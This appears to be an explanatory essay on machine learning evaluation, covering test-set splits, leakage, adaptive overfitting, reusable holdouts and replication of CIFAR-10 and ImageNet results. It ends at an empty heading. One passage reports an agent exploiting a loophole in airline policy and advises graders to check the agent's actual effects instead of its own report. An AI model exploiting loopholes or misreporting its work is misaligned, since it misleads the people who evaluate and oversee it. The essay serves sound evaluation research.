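# Which Principles of Machine Learning Evaluation Have Lasted, from Early Classifiers to AI Agents

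## What an evaluation claims, and how the systems under test have changed

Machine learning evaluation measures how well a system that has learned from data performs a task. The usual method goes back to about 1960. Researchers hold back some of their data while they build a system, test the finished system on that data, and compare the result with other systems' results. Engineers first used the method on machines that read handwritten characters. Laboratories now use versions of it on chatbots and on programs that repair software. These systems differ from character readers in ways that affect what a test result means.

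### Ten thousand digits

Take a program that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a small grey image and its output is a digit from 0 to 9. The best-known collection of such images, MNIST, dates from 1998. It has 60,000 images for building the program and 10,000 for testing it, each with the right digit attached as a label. The 60,000 are the training set: the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers on these images mostly match the labels. The 10,000 are the held-out test set, data that stay out of training and serve only to measure performance. The share of test images that the program misreads is its score, and several programs' scores in order make a ranking. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept such a ranking on his website. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, reproduce it as it stood in February 1999. A few of its lines:

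| Method | Test error | Images misread |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours (go by the most similar training images) | 5.0% | 500 |
| Two-layer neural network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 470 |
| LeNet-5, a deeper network, trained with distorted copies | 0.8% | 80 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, several networks combined | 0.7% | 70 |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide benchmarks like MNIST into a learning problem, a dataset already split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. They report that the best current accuracy on MNIST is about 99.87%, or about 13 errors in 10,000. MNIST is therefore close to saturation, where the best systems all score so high that the test no longer separates them.

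People have already labelled those 10,000 images, so the score is useful for what it suggests about digits that no one has labelled. Every evaluation is an inference from a sample of tasks to a population, the full range of cases from which the test items come and to which the conclusion applies. Freiesleben and Zezulka state this inference formally. A program's empirical error is its average error over the test items. Its expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is its average error over the population, where f is the program, X an image, Y the true label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. Researchers can observe only the empirical error, which estimates the expected error well if the test items are independent of the program, are drawn independently from one unchanging population, and are numerous enough. Stronger conclusions need further assumptions. The general form is M(F) ∧ A → I, where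 measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I.

What a score means depends on the population the test cases come from. MNIST's images come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote NIST's original training digits, and 500 high-school students wrote its test digits. A score on that split measured how well a program trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students', which is a test under distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which a system learned or was tested and those it meets later. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before making their own split, so an MNIST score measures how well a program reads more of the same mixture. Both measurements are useful, but there is no reason to expect the two scores to match. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas,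 Hardt and Narayanan, denies that a bare statement of the best accuracy "for image classification" can be true or false, because the number depends so heavily on which images are used.

People also usually need to read whole numbers, such as ZIP codes and the amounts on cheques. If a program misreads 0.8% of digits and its errors fall independently, it will get about 4% of five-digit codes wrong. In practice one person writes all five digits, so errors may cluster by writer, and we can't calculate the error rate for whole numbers from the digit score alone. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, used the records of who wrote which NIST digit to assemble numbers with all their digits from one writer, and found that classifiers with good scores on isolated digits could do poorly on them. A good MNIST score is evidence that a program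 can read isolated digits, but doesn't support the broader claim that it can read handwritten numbers. The gap between what a test measures and what its name suggests is even wider for tests of "reasoning" or "language understanding". Construct validity is the term for whether a score is evidence about the ability in the test's name.

### From punch cards to agents

In the 1950s several American laboratories had methods for reading handwriting, and each had tested its method on its own characters. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and had 50 people write out the 26 capital letters and ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then used these characters to test a method that Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had published. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, reports that the method read 78.4% of its inventors'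 characters correctly but only 19.6% of Highleyman's. Bledsoe had expected much better and asked Highleyman for the cards. He fitted his method to the characters from 40 of the writers, tested it on those from the other ten, and still got about 60% wrong. This may have been the first train-test split. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%, and a later team at the Stanford Research Institute reached 31.7%. That team also had people read the characters, which gave an early human baseline of 15.7% error.

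Highleyman had a low opinion of his cards as a benchmark, and called them an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". He was more careful about how to test. His paper *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) treats designing a machine and testing it as separate stages that use different samples, and examines how good an estimate the observed error rate is and how that estimate improves as the sample grows.

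Four things were obviously true of these experiments. The experimenters knew what the machine had learned from, because they had fed it the cards. The machine did one task and gave one answer per character, and reading a card did not alter the card.

The 1980s left all four unchanged, but researchers could no longer assume that the test data were new to whoever was designing the system. In computing, "benchmark" already meant running the same program on several computers to decide which to buy, as Raji and colleagues recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, brought a similar discipline to speech recognition, a field that had promised too much and lost its funders' trust. He had NIST create shared datasets and run the comparisons. One of the datasets was TIMIT, with 630 speakers reading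 ten sentences each, released as a prototype on CD-ROM in 1988. Around the same time David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Splitting data was already common, but Hardt and Recht stress that it was new for everyone to reuse the same split. Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. With public benchmarks, they routinely used earlier scores on a test set to choose the next system to try on it, a practice called adaptivity.

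Companies also adopted the format. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A team won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning system. It was too complicated to be worth the engineering work, and Netflix had meanwhile begun streaming films, so it could see what people watched and cared less about their ratings.

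ImageNet was larger than its predecessors but conservative in design. The contest built on it ran from 2010 to 2017 and used roughly a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. Contestants knew which images their systems were trained on, the systems only classified photographs, and the test file did not change. In 2012 a deep neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning.

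Language models ended two of the four conditions. These models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and companies train them on whatever text they can collect, much of it from the web, so outsiders seldom know what the training data contain. This can lead to leakage, which is any route by which information about the test answers reaches a system during its development. One form is contamination, where the training data include the test items or close equivalents. A developer can also prepare a model for the kind of task a test uses without showing it any test items, which is called training on the test task. Language models also ended the condition that each model performs one task. A user states the task in words, as a prompt, and the same model can translate, summarise or sit an examination. Benchmarks became broader as a result. MMLU, for years the standard one, has 14,042 multiple-choice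 questions on 57 subjects and combines the results into one score.

With agents, the output is no longer a single response, and the same input no longer reliably recurs. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools and acting on an environment to finish a task, inside a layer of software (the scaffold) that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In SWE-bench, an agent must resolve a real issue from a GitHub software project, and in WebArena it must carry out tasks on a simulated web. The output is a long chain of actions and replies, called a trajectory. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a move from scoring single responses to assessing whole trajectories, and *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) classifies trajectories by whether they connect the system to tools, users, other agents or a mixture of these. According to *Grounded Scaling*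 (2026), the common agent benchmarks are partly random, since web pages change between runs and the replies of outside services vary.

An agent can also change the environment it is tested in. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that files left over from one trial can help an agent in the next, and a full disk can make it fail, so trials that look independent may not be. Agents find loopholes too. In one flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a gap in the airline's policy and solved the customer's problem, but failed the test as written. El Filali and Bedar recommend wiping the environment before every trial and grading its final state afterward. For example, if the task was to send an email, the grader (whatever decides if an answer is right) should check the mail server's log and ignore the agent's report that it sent one.

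### Principle, procedure and guarantee

The advice to hold out a test set conflates a principle, a procedure and a guarantee. The principle is to judge a system on cases it did not learn from. Randomly splitting the data is a procedure for doing so. The guarantee is a mathematical bound on the likely gap between the test score and the expected error. If a researcher fixes a program before testing it on n independent cases from the population, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For 10,000 images, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

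The principle of testing a system on new material can still hold when a particular procedure for applying it fails, as Highleyman's cards show. Each of his 50 writers supplied 36 characters. If Bledsoe had drawn his 360 test characters at random from the whole pile, nearly every writer would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and the score would have measured how well the machine read the handwriting of those 50 people. Bledsoe wanted to know how well it would read strangers' handwriting, so he divided the cards by writer. A random split of exam questions fails in a similar way for a language model if both halves have been on the web for years, because the model may have memorised the test questions, but the principle still applies.

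The guarantee is more fragile than either because it requires the program to be independent of the test set. A designer who looks at the score, changes the program and tests again loses that independence, even if no test image was used in training. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook already called this "training on the testing data". A guarantee can also hold but be of little use. Netflix chose its winner on a secret set of ratings that had not been used for the running leaderboard, so the final score was a sound estimate of how well the program predicted ratings, but by 2009 Netflix mostly wanted to predict something other than ratings.

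### Whether the old practice still works

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces benchmarking to "one simple trick": split the data, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, he accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research and invite gaming, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." He argues that they worked anyway, without theoretical support, since statisticians said to lock test sets away and practitioners put them on the internet. On his account, benchmarks ranked models dependably, since the order of image classifiers largely held on new test sets even where their scores did not. Language models put that dependability at risk. If one model has been trained for the kind of question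 on the test and another has not, the ranking reflects preparation as well as ability, so Hardt proposes giving every model the same further training on the task before comparing them. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. And as models surpass the people who grade them, researchers run short of ways to test them.

El Filali and Bedar write for people who must decide whether to let an agent act unsupervised, and they argue that static benchmarks, aggregate scores and one-off successes now obscure how agents behave. Suppose an agent rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, about 97%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The first figure is the relevant one for a developer who can pick the best of three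 drafts, and the second for an airline with three customers waiting. This argument only partly conflicts with Hardt's, because a ranking can put the right agent on top even when that agent is unfit for the job. They disagree mainly about whether evaluation is chiefly for comparing models or for deciding how far to trust a particular system. The evidence on the two sides is also uneven. Hardt can point to experiments in which rankings held, though they come mainly from image classification, where all four of the old conditions were in place. El Filali and Bedar use practitioners' guides and worked examples to make a good case that a single average hides unreliability, but they don't establish whether rankings of agents are any less stable than rankings of classifiers were.

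## Held-out test data: what a split guarantees

A program can get every training example right and still be useless on new cases. For example, a lookup table for handwritten digits could store the 60,000 MNIST training images with their labels, return the stored label for those images, and guess at random for any others. Its training error would be zero, but it would misread about 90% of new images because there are ten digits to guess from. When every input is unique, high accuracy on the training set "means nothing", according to the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* in Dive into Deep Learning.

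Real models rarely memorise so completely, but their training scores still overstate how well they will do on new data. Fitting adjusts a model until its errors on the training examples are small, and part of that adjustment fits accidents of those particular examples. Statisticians knew of this effect before machine learning existed. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) traces the work back to 1931, when Larson randomly divided an educational dataset to see how far a regression's correlation with the outcome shrank on data not used to fit it. Ten years later, Horst studied the prediction of success in marriage and found that the drop between his original sample and a check sample depended strongly on how he had constructed the predictor.

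### Training, validation and test parts

Researchers now usually have a validation set in addition to the training and test sets. They use it to choose between versions of the model, such as a large network and a small one. They use the test set only after making those choices, to score the chosen model.

When a model is selected for having the highest validation score, that score can't also serve as its test score, because it is partly due to luck. If twenty models are only as accurate as a coin toss and make errors independently, the best of them will typically get about 59 of 100 yes-or-no validation items right, but it will average 50 on 100 new items.

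Holding out test data is a problem when there is little data to begin with. A hospital that reserves 20 of its 100 patients for testing loses a fifth of its training data and can measure accuracy only in steps of five percentage points. Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. The researcher fits the model on 99 patients, predicts the one left out, repeats this for every patient and averages the 100 errors. Stone quotes the statisticians Mosteller and Tukey, who wrote that the method "squeezes the data almost dry". To save computation, researchers often set aside a fifth or a tenth of the data at a time.

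Stone was chiefly interested in using cross-validation to choose a model as well as to assess it. If a researcher compares several models this way and reports the winner's score, that score tends to be too high, because the winner may have won partly by luck. Stone's remedy was a "two-deep" analysis. With 100 patients, the researcher sets one aside, runs the entire comparison by cross-validation on the other 99, and uses the winner to predict the outcome for the patient left out. Doing this for every patient means fitting models without each of the 4,950 possible pairs. Stone thought the word "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence" and preferred "assessment".

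Efron and Tibshirani (1997) describe the cross-validation estimate as nearly unbiased but often highly variable. It is about right on average over many datasets but can be well off on the only dataset a researcher has. In their simulations, estimates based on random resampling of the data (the bootstrap) were less variable, an improvement roughly equal to that from a 60% larger training set. A cross-validation score also measures a way of building models more than any particular model, since it averages over many slightly different ones.

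### The bound and its two conditions

Let the penalty for an answer lie between 0 and 1. Another name for a model's expected error over the population is its population loss, L(f), and for its empirical error on the n test items, its test loss, L̂(f). For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than a margin ε:

P(|L̂(f) − L(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

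Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000, that is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136, the 1.4 percentage points already mentioned. The nearest-neighbour program on LeCun's 1999 list misread 5.0% of the MNIST test images, so if its makers fixed it before testing, its error over the population should lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With 1,000 items the margin is 4.3 points, and with 100 it is 13.6.

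These margins allow for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. When errors are rare, the score varies less than the bound suggests. For LeNet-5, with an error rate of 0.8%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.2 percentage points.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it learned, so a lookup table and a network with a billion parameters get the same margin. This works because the model was fixed before the test items were used, which makes its penalties on them n independent draws from a distribution whose average is the population loss. Its penalties on the training items don't have this property, because fitting selected the model for making them small. A guarantee based on training data alone has to allow for every model that fitting could have selected, and Dive into Deep Learning suggests that for deep networks this might take trillions of examples.

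The bound therefore requires test items that are drawn independently from the population the claim is about and are fresh, meaning that whoever or whatever chose the model had no access to them.

### How splits fail in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which scientists from 17 fields had checked machine learning papers in their own field. Every review reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly, and some of their eight types involve only a test set that represents the wrong population, without any information about the test answers.

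Often the training and test sets contain data from the same people. One histopathology study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its training and test sets held different observations of the same patients. A model can score well on such a test by learning traits peculiar to each patient. Bledsoe avoided the equivalent mistake in the 1960s by dividing Highleyman's characters by writer. The remedy is still to keep all the data from each person, or each family of related proteins, in the same set.

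It isn't always obvious which unit to keep on one side of the split. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, finds no single right answer, because the split determines what kind of generalisation the test measures. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a text dataset that was split by holding out whole families of examples. No family was on both sides of the split, and no test row appeared word for word in the training data. Yet all 114,321 test rows used a phrase that also occurred in training, and the label depended on the phrase. The project's records had listed this overlap from the beginning, but nobody had read that field.

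Splitting by unit also reduces the effective sample size. *CFM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for pretrained models of wireless channels, assigns each pedestrian's path to one part of the data. In one of its datasets, all 908 test samples come from a single path. Hoeffding's formula with n = 908 gives a margin of 4.5 points, but samples along one path resemble each other, so n is closer to one for a claim about other people's paths.

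Splitting ten years of records at random means training a model partly on records from 2023 and testing it on some from 2019. Real forecasts can't use data from the future, so Kapoor and Narayanan require that no test record be older than the training data. A single column can also leak future information. One study predicted hypertension from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for hypertension.

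Preprocessing before the split is harder to notice because it looks routine. If a researcher copies examples of a rare disease to balance the dataset and then splits it, copies of the same case can land on both sides. Choosing which measurements to use before the split can distort the test result just as much. If a dataset has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 measurements that are random coin tosses, about 16 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 35 patients by luck. A researcher who picks one of these before splitting the data can expect it to be right for about 70% of the test patients, but it will be right for only half of all new patients. Choosing the measurement using only the training data removes this error.

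By May 2024 the list on *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University website that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, had grown to 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 affected papers. A review of legal prediction found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, while one of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Some reviews discuss only one flawed paper, and the papers are not a random sample of the literature, so we can't use the list to estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole. The list probably understates the number of affected papers, because most reviewers read the articles without checking the code. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total "a vast underestimate" in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, though they offer this as a hypothesis.

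In their own study of civil war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers. Four compared complex machine learning models with logistic regression, an older and much simpler statistical method, and reported that the complex models performed better. All four had leakage. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two misused a dataset with values already filled in, and one gave its models variables that stood in for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression, so leakage can change how models rank as well as inflate their scores. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the articles, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan want authors to answer 21 questions about how they kept their training and test data apart.

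### When someone else has trained the model

The scientists in these cases could have repaired their splits because they controlled the training data. The user of a model trained on the web lacks that control, and splitting published test questions affects only what happens to the model afterward.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) withheld one family of web attacks at a time, such as cross-site scripting, and tested detectors on it. The withheld family was new to a detector trained for the experiment. For a pretrained model, only a rescaling of its scores and a threshold were fitted. When the threshold was set from harmless traffic, the model's decision on any request was the same whichever family was withheld. The split had no effect on what the model had learned in pretraining. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) concludes that validation and test data for pretrained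 models must be secret or must date from after training.

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves that an evaluator usually can't manage with test items that the developer may have used. Evaluation without fresh data works if, and only if, a limited number of distinct inputs makes up nearly all of the population. Otherwise, inputs outside the test set are common, and two models could both answer every test item correctly while one is always right on those other inputs and the other is always wrong. An evaluator who sees only their answers to the test items can't tell them apart, so any estimate will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

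In some populations, the same inputs recur. Passengers will often ask a transit agency's chatbot what a monthly pass costs, and a correct answer is useful to them even if the model memorised it. Removing the question because it appears all over the web would give a less accurate picture of the service. But stale items are an inefficient substitute for fresh ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² for a fresh test and k/ε² for a stale one in which k distinct inputs dominate, so a stale test with 1,000 common questions needs something like a thousand times as many samples.

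Talwar also cites a finding that over 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall under one of 66 tasks. That is suggestive, but the theorem counts identical inputs, and two requests to fix a program are rarely identical. Fresh inputs without answers can help when the right answers follow an exact rule that lets an evaluator check one answer against others, as with certain mathematical functions, but most questions people ask a language model have no such rule. Fresh items with answers restore the ordinary guarantee for any population, and evaluators have three main ways of getting them.

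**Private test sets.** The Netflix contest relied on about three million secret ratings. Contestants did not have these answers, so they could not leak them into their models, whereas a scientist usually holds the whole dataset while building the model. But Talwar notes that hidden tests can leak through break-ins or repeated measurement, and that perhaps only large institutions can protect them. Smaller projects may have to rely on developers' promises. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), which will test translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, plans to publish all 600 items and ask developers not to look at 180 of them. No existing model will have seen those 180 on the day of release, but the paper expects web crawlers to collect them eventually.

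**Items from after the training cutoff.** A model can't have memorised something that hadn't happened when it was trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) applies this to pretrained forecasting models, whose makers say they can predict an unseen series better than methods fitted to it. The usual test archives are public and older than the models. The study replaced them with seven groups of series from five domains, all from institutions that continuously publish new figures, and tested only on observations made after training. The pretrained models were clearly better in some domains and clearly not in others, depending on how familiar the domain was from the pretraining data. Later test data therefore guarantees that a model hasn't seen the answers, but a good score in a familiar domain is weak evidence about performance in an unfamiliar one. Later items also stop offering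 this guarantee once developers train new models, and *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* considers it unsustainable to keep replacing benchmarks at that pace.

**Held-out environments and task families.** Agents can keep learning after their developers have finished training them, for example by writing notes for later use. An evaluator can control this later learning and exclude whole kinds of task from it. The sample size is then the number of scenarios. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) collected 7,350 responses from seven models and checkpoints, which yielded 14,700 scored records, but each of its two held-out splits contained only 100 scenarios. The paper warns that repeating scenarios does not add independent cases. It also does not treat the splits as an untouched final test, because its training curriculum and measuring instrument were developed alongside earlier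 evaluations.

### Five tasks to learn from and five to test on

In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such a split. It has 24 groups of five training tasks and five test tasks, and each group is set in one simulated business environment, such as a medical-records system. Each environment has rules that the agent can't know from general knowledge, for instance which customers a company puts first or whom it has blacklisted. Every training task involves a few of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. The agent works through the training tasks and writes down what it has learned. A new copy of the agent then takes the test with those notes, and its gain over an agent without notes measures the learning.

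Every form of training helped all four agents, by between 2.59 and 16.44 percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 50.6% to about 67%. A model given all the hidden rules scored 91.6%, so the agents had missed much of what there was to learn. Comparing each agent with an untrained copy of itself is a sensible way to handle unknown pretraining, because anything learned in pretraining affects both scores.

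The selection of the environments complicates the result. Software agents generated the tasks, and another agent tried each group of tasks before it entered the benchmark. A group qualified only if this agent scored roughly 40–60% on it without training, gained about 10 to 30 points from training and stayed below 80%. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, is also one of the four systems in the results, so the selection nearly guaranteed that it would show a gain like the 15.14 points reported. The other three systems played no part in the selection, and their best gains, from 5.21 to 16.44 points, are better evidence that agents learn from the training tasks. Because the environments were chosen for being teachable, they are not a random sample of businesses, and the average gain does not estimate what a typical company would see.

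The split also withholds only tasks, so it tests whether an agent that has worked in one company's system can handle new jobs in the same system. To see if the learning carried over to other systems, Zhou and colleagues took one group each from customer relations, resource planning and finance, trained agents on one and tested them on the others. Training on worked answers lowered the score in five of the six transfers, by up to 5.0 points. Training on feedback from the agents' own attempts raised it in three of the six. Three groups are too few to settle which kind of training transfers better, but a firm that wants to move a trained agent from finance to resource planning would need to test it there first.

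## Using the same test set many times

Textbooks tell researchers to use a test set once. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's standard text, which *Datasets* quotes, recommends keeping it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Machine learning researchers mostly ignore this advice. Hardt reports that CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Most of those papers involved many more tests than they reported. In theory, adaptivity, or letting earlier scores guide the next attempt, can quickly ruin a test set. But researchers have found little damage in the areas they have checked, which are image classification and data science contests.

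### How fast a test set can wear out

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before testing any of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of one score, extends to all k scores if we add up the chances that each one is off:

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, this gives ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)). With 10,000 test items, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models. The margin grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm.

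The calculation fails if the researcher chooses each model based on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that in the worst case the error then grows like √(k/n). For the same 1,000 models (k) and 10,000 items (n), √(k/n) is about 0.32, or 32 percentage points. This rate leaves out a constant factor, so the actual error depends on how the researcher exploits the earlier scores.

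Blum and Hardt describe one such attack. A contestant has to label 10,000 test items yes or no, and never looks at them. She submits 1,000 lists of coin tosses and keeps the roughly 500 that score at least 50%, which average about 50.4%. Her final list gives each item the majority answer of those 500. The small advantages add up, and the final list scores about 57%, although nothing in her method would help label a new item. Without the majority vote, the best of her 1,000 lists would have scored only about 51.6%. The attack gains 7 points, well short of 32, but four times as many submissions would roughly double the gain.

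An honest analyst can make a similar mistake while following what looks like good practice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 measurements. The measurements and labels are all random noise. The analyst keeps the measurements that correlate with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out data. She combines the 500 strongest into a classifier and tests it on the held-out data. It scores over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The score is inflated because she had already used the held-out data to choose the measurements, so it was no longer an independent test. Cross-validation would not have helped, because she would still have chosen the measurements and tested the classifier on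 the same data.

### Limiting what the test set gives away

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout. The analyst can study the training data freely, but she can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When she asks how accurate a classifier is, Thresholdout calculates the classifier's accuracy on both sets. If the two figures are close (within about four percentage points in the experiments), it returns the training figure, so she learns only that the held-out figure is similar. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. After it has done this a set number of times, it stops answering.

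The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. Here the records are test items, and if no answer depends much on any one of them, the analyst can't fit her classifier to their quirks. The number of questions she can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of misleading training figures she gets grows more slowly than the square of that size. With Thresholdout, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out data. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements weakly informative, she still found a good classifier. However, they ran these experiments with settings below those their proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover the results.

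Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method designed for contests. The leaderboard shows a contestant's new score only if it beats her previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, she can see at most about 100 improvements, however often she submits. She would therefore learn nothing from most of the coin-toss lists in the attack. The bound on the leaderboard's error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm.

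The Ladder achieves this by solving an easier problem than Thresholdout. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions. The Ladder avoids that limit because it tracks only the best model so far and doesn't estimate the error of submissions that fail to beat it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the method and improved the error rate from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Contestants can still weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

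Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, with only a few changes of place in the top ten. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary contest. The original leaderboard showed little overfitting, however, so the result isn't evidence that the contest needed the Ladder.

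### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) set out to find how much damage a decade of reuse had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two most popular image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original came from, and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Students had labelled the original, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new set of 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals. As in the original, they paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to pick out the images that showed each class. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images.

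They then tested models from about a decade of research. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed:

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
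| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the populations they come from:

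L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, is how much better the model looks because it was tuned on the old test set. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, arises if the new images are drawn from a harder or easier population. The generalization gap, L_D′ − L_S′, comes from chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point, so it can't explain a drop of 11 points.

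One model's scores can't separate adaptivity from a change in the images, but the pattern across many models can help. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had inflated their scores, their gains over earlier models should shrink on new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite, and straight lines fit their results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

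ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

On CIFAR-10, an increase in accuracy from 90% to 95% on the old images predicts an increase from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. The slopes for both datasets are clearly above 1, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet.

A slope above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that later models cope better with new images. The best CIFAR-10 model lost fewer percentage points than the earlier random-features model, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Recht and colleagues also use a simple model, in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, to show that harder images alone could produce this kind of regular pattern. The results do rule out the most worrying possibility, that the field's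 later gains existed only on the old test images.

The choice of images had a large effect on accuracy. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers had selected each candidate image, and built two more test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, models scored on average 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on the main new set. All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points, roughly as much as it varied among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner.

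This makes a distribution gap the most likely cause of the drops, but it doesn't fully explain them. Workers selected the images in the main new set slightly more often than the originals (73% of the time versus 71%), so on this measure the new set should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not affect the slopes. Ruling that out would require a second test set drawn from exactly the same population and kept hidden from the start.

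### A hidden half in every Kaggle contest

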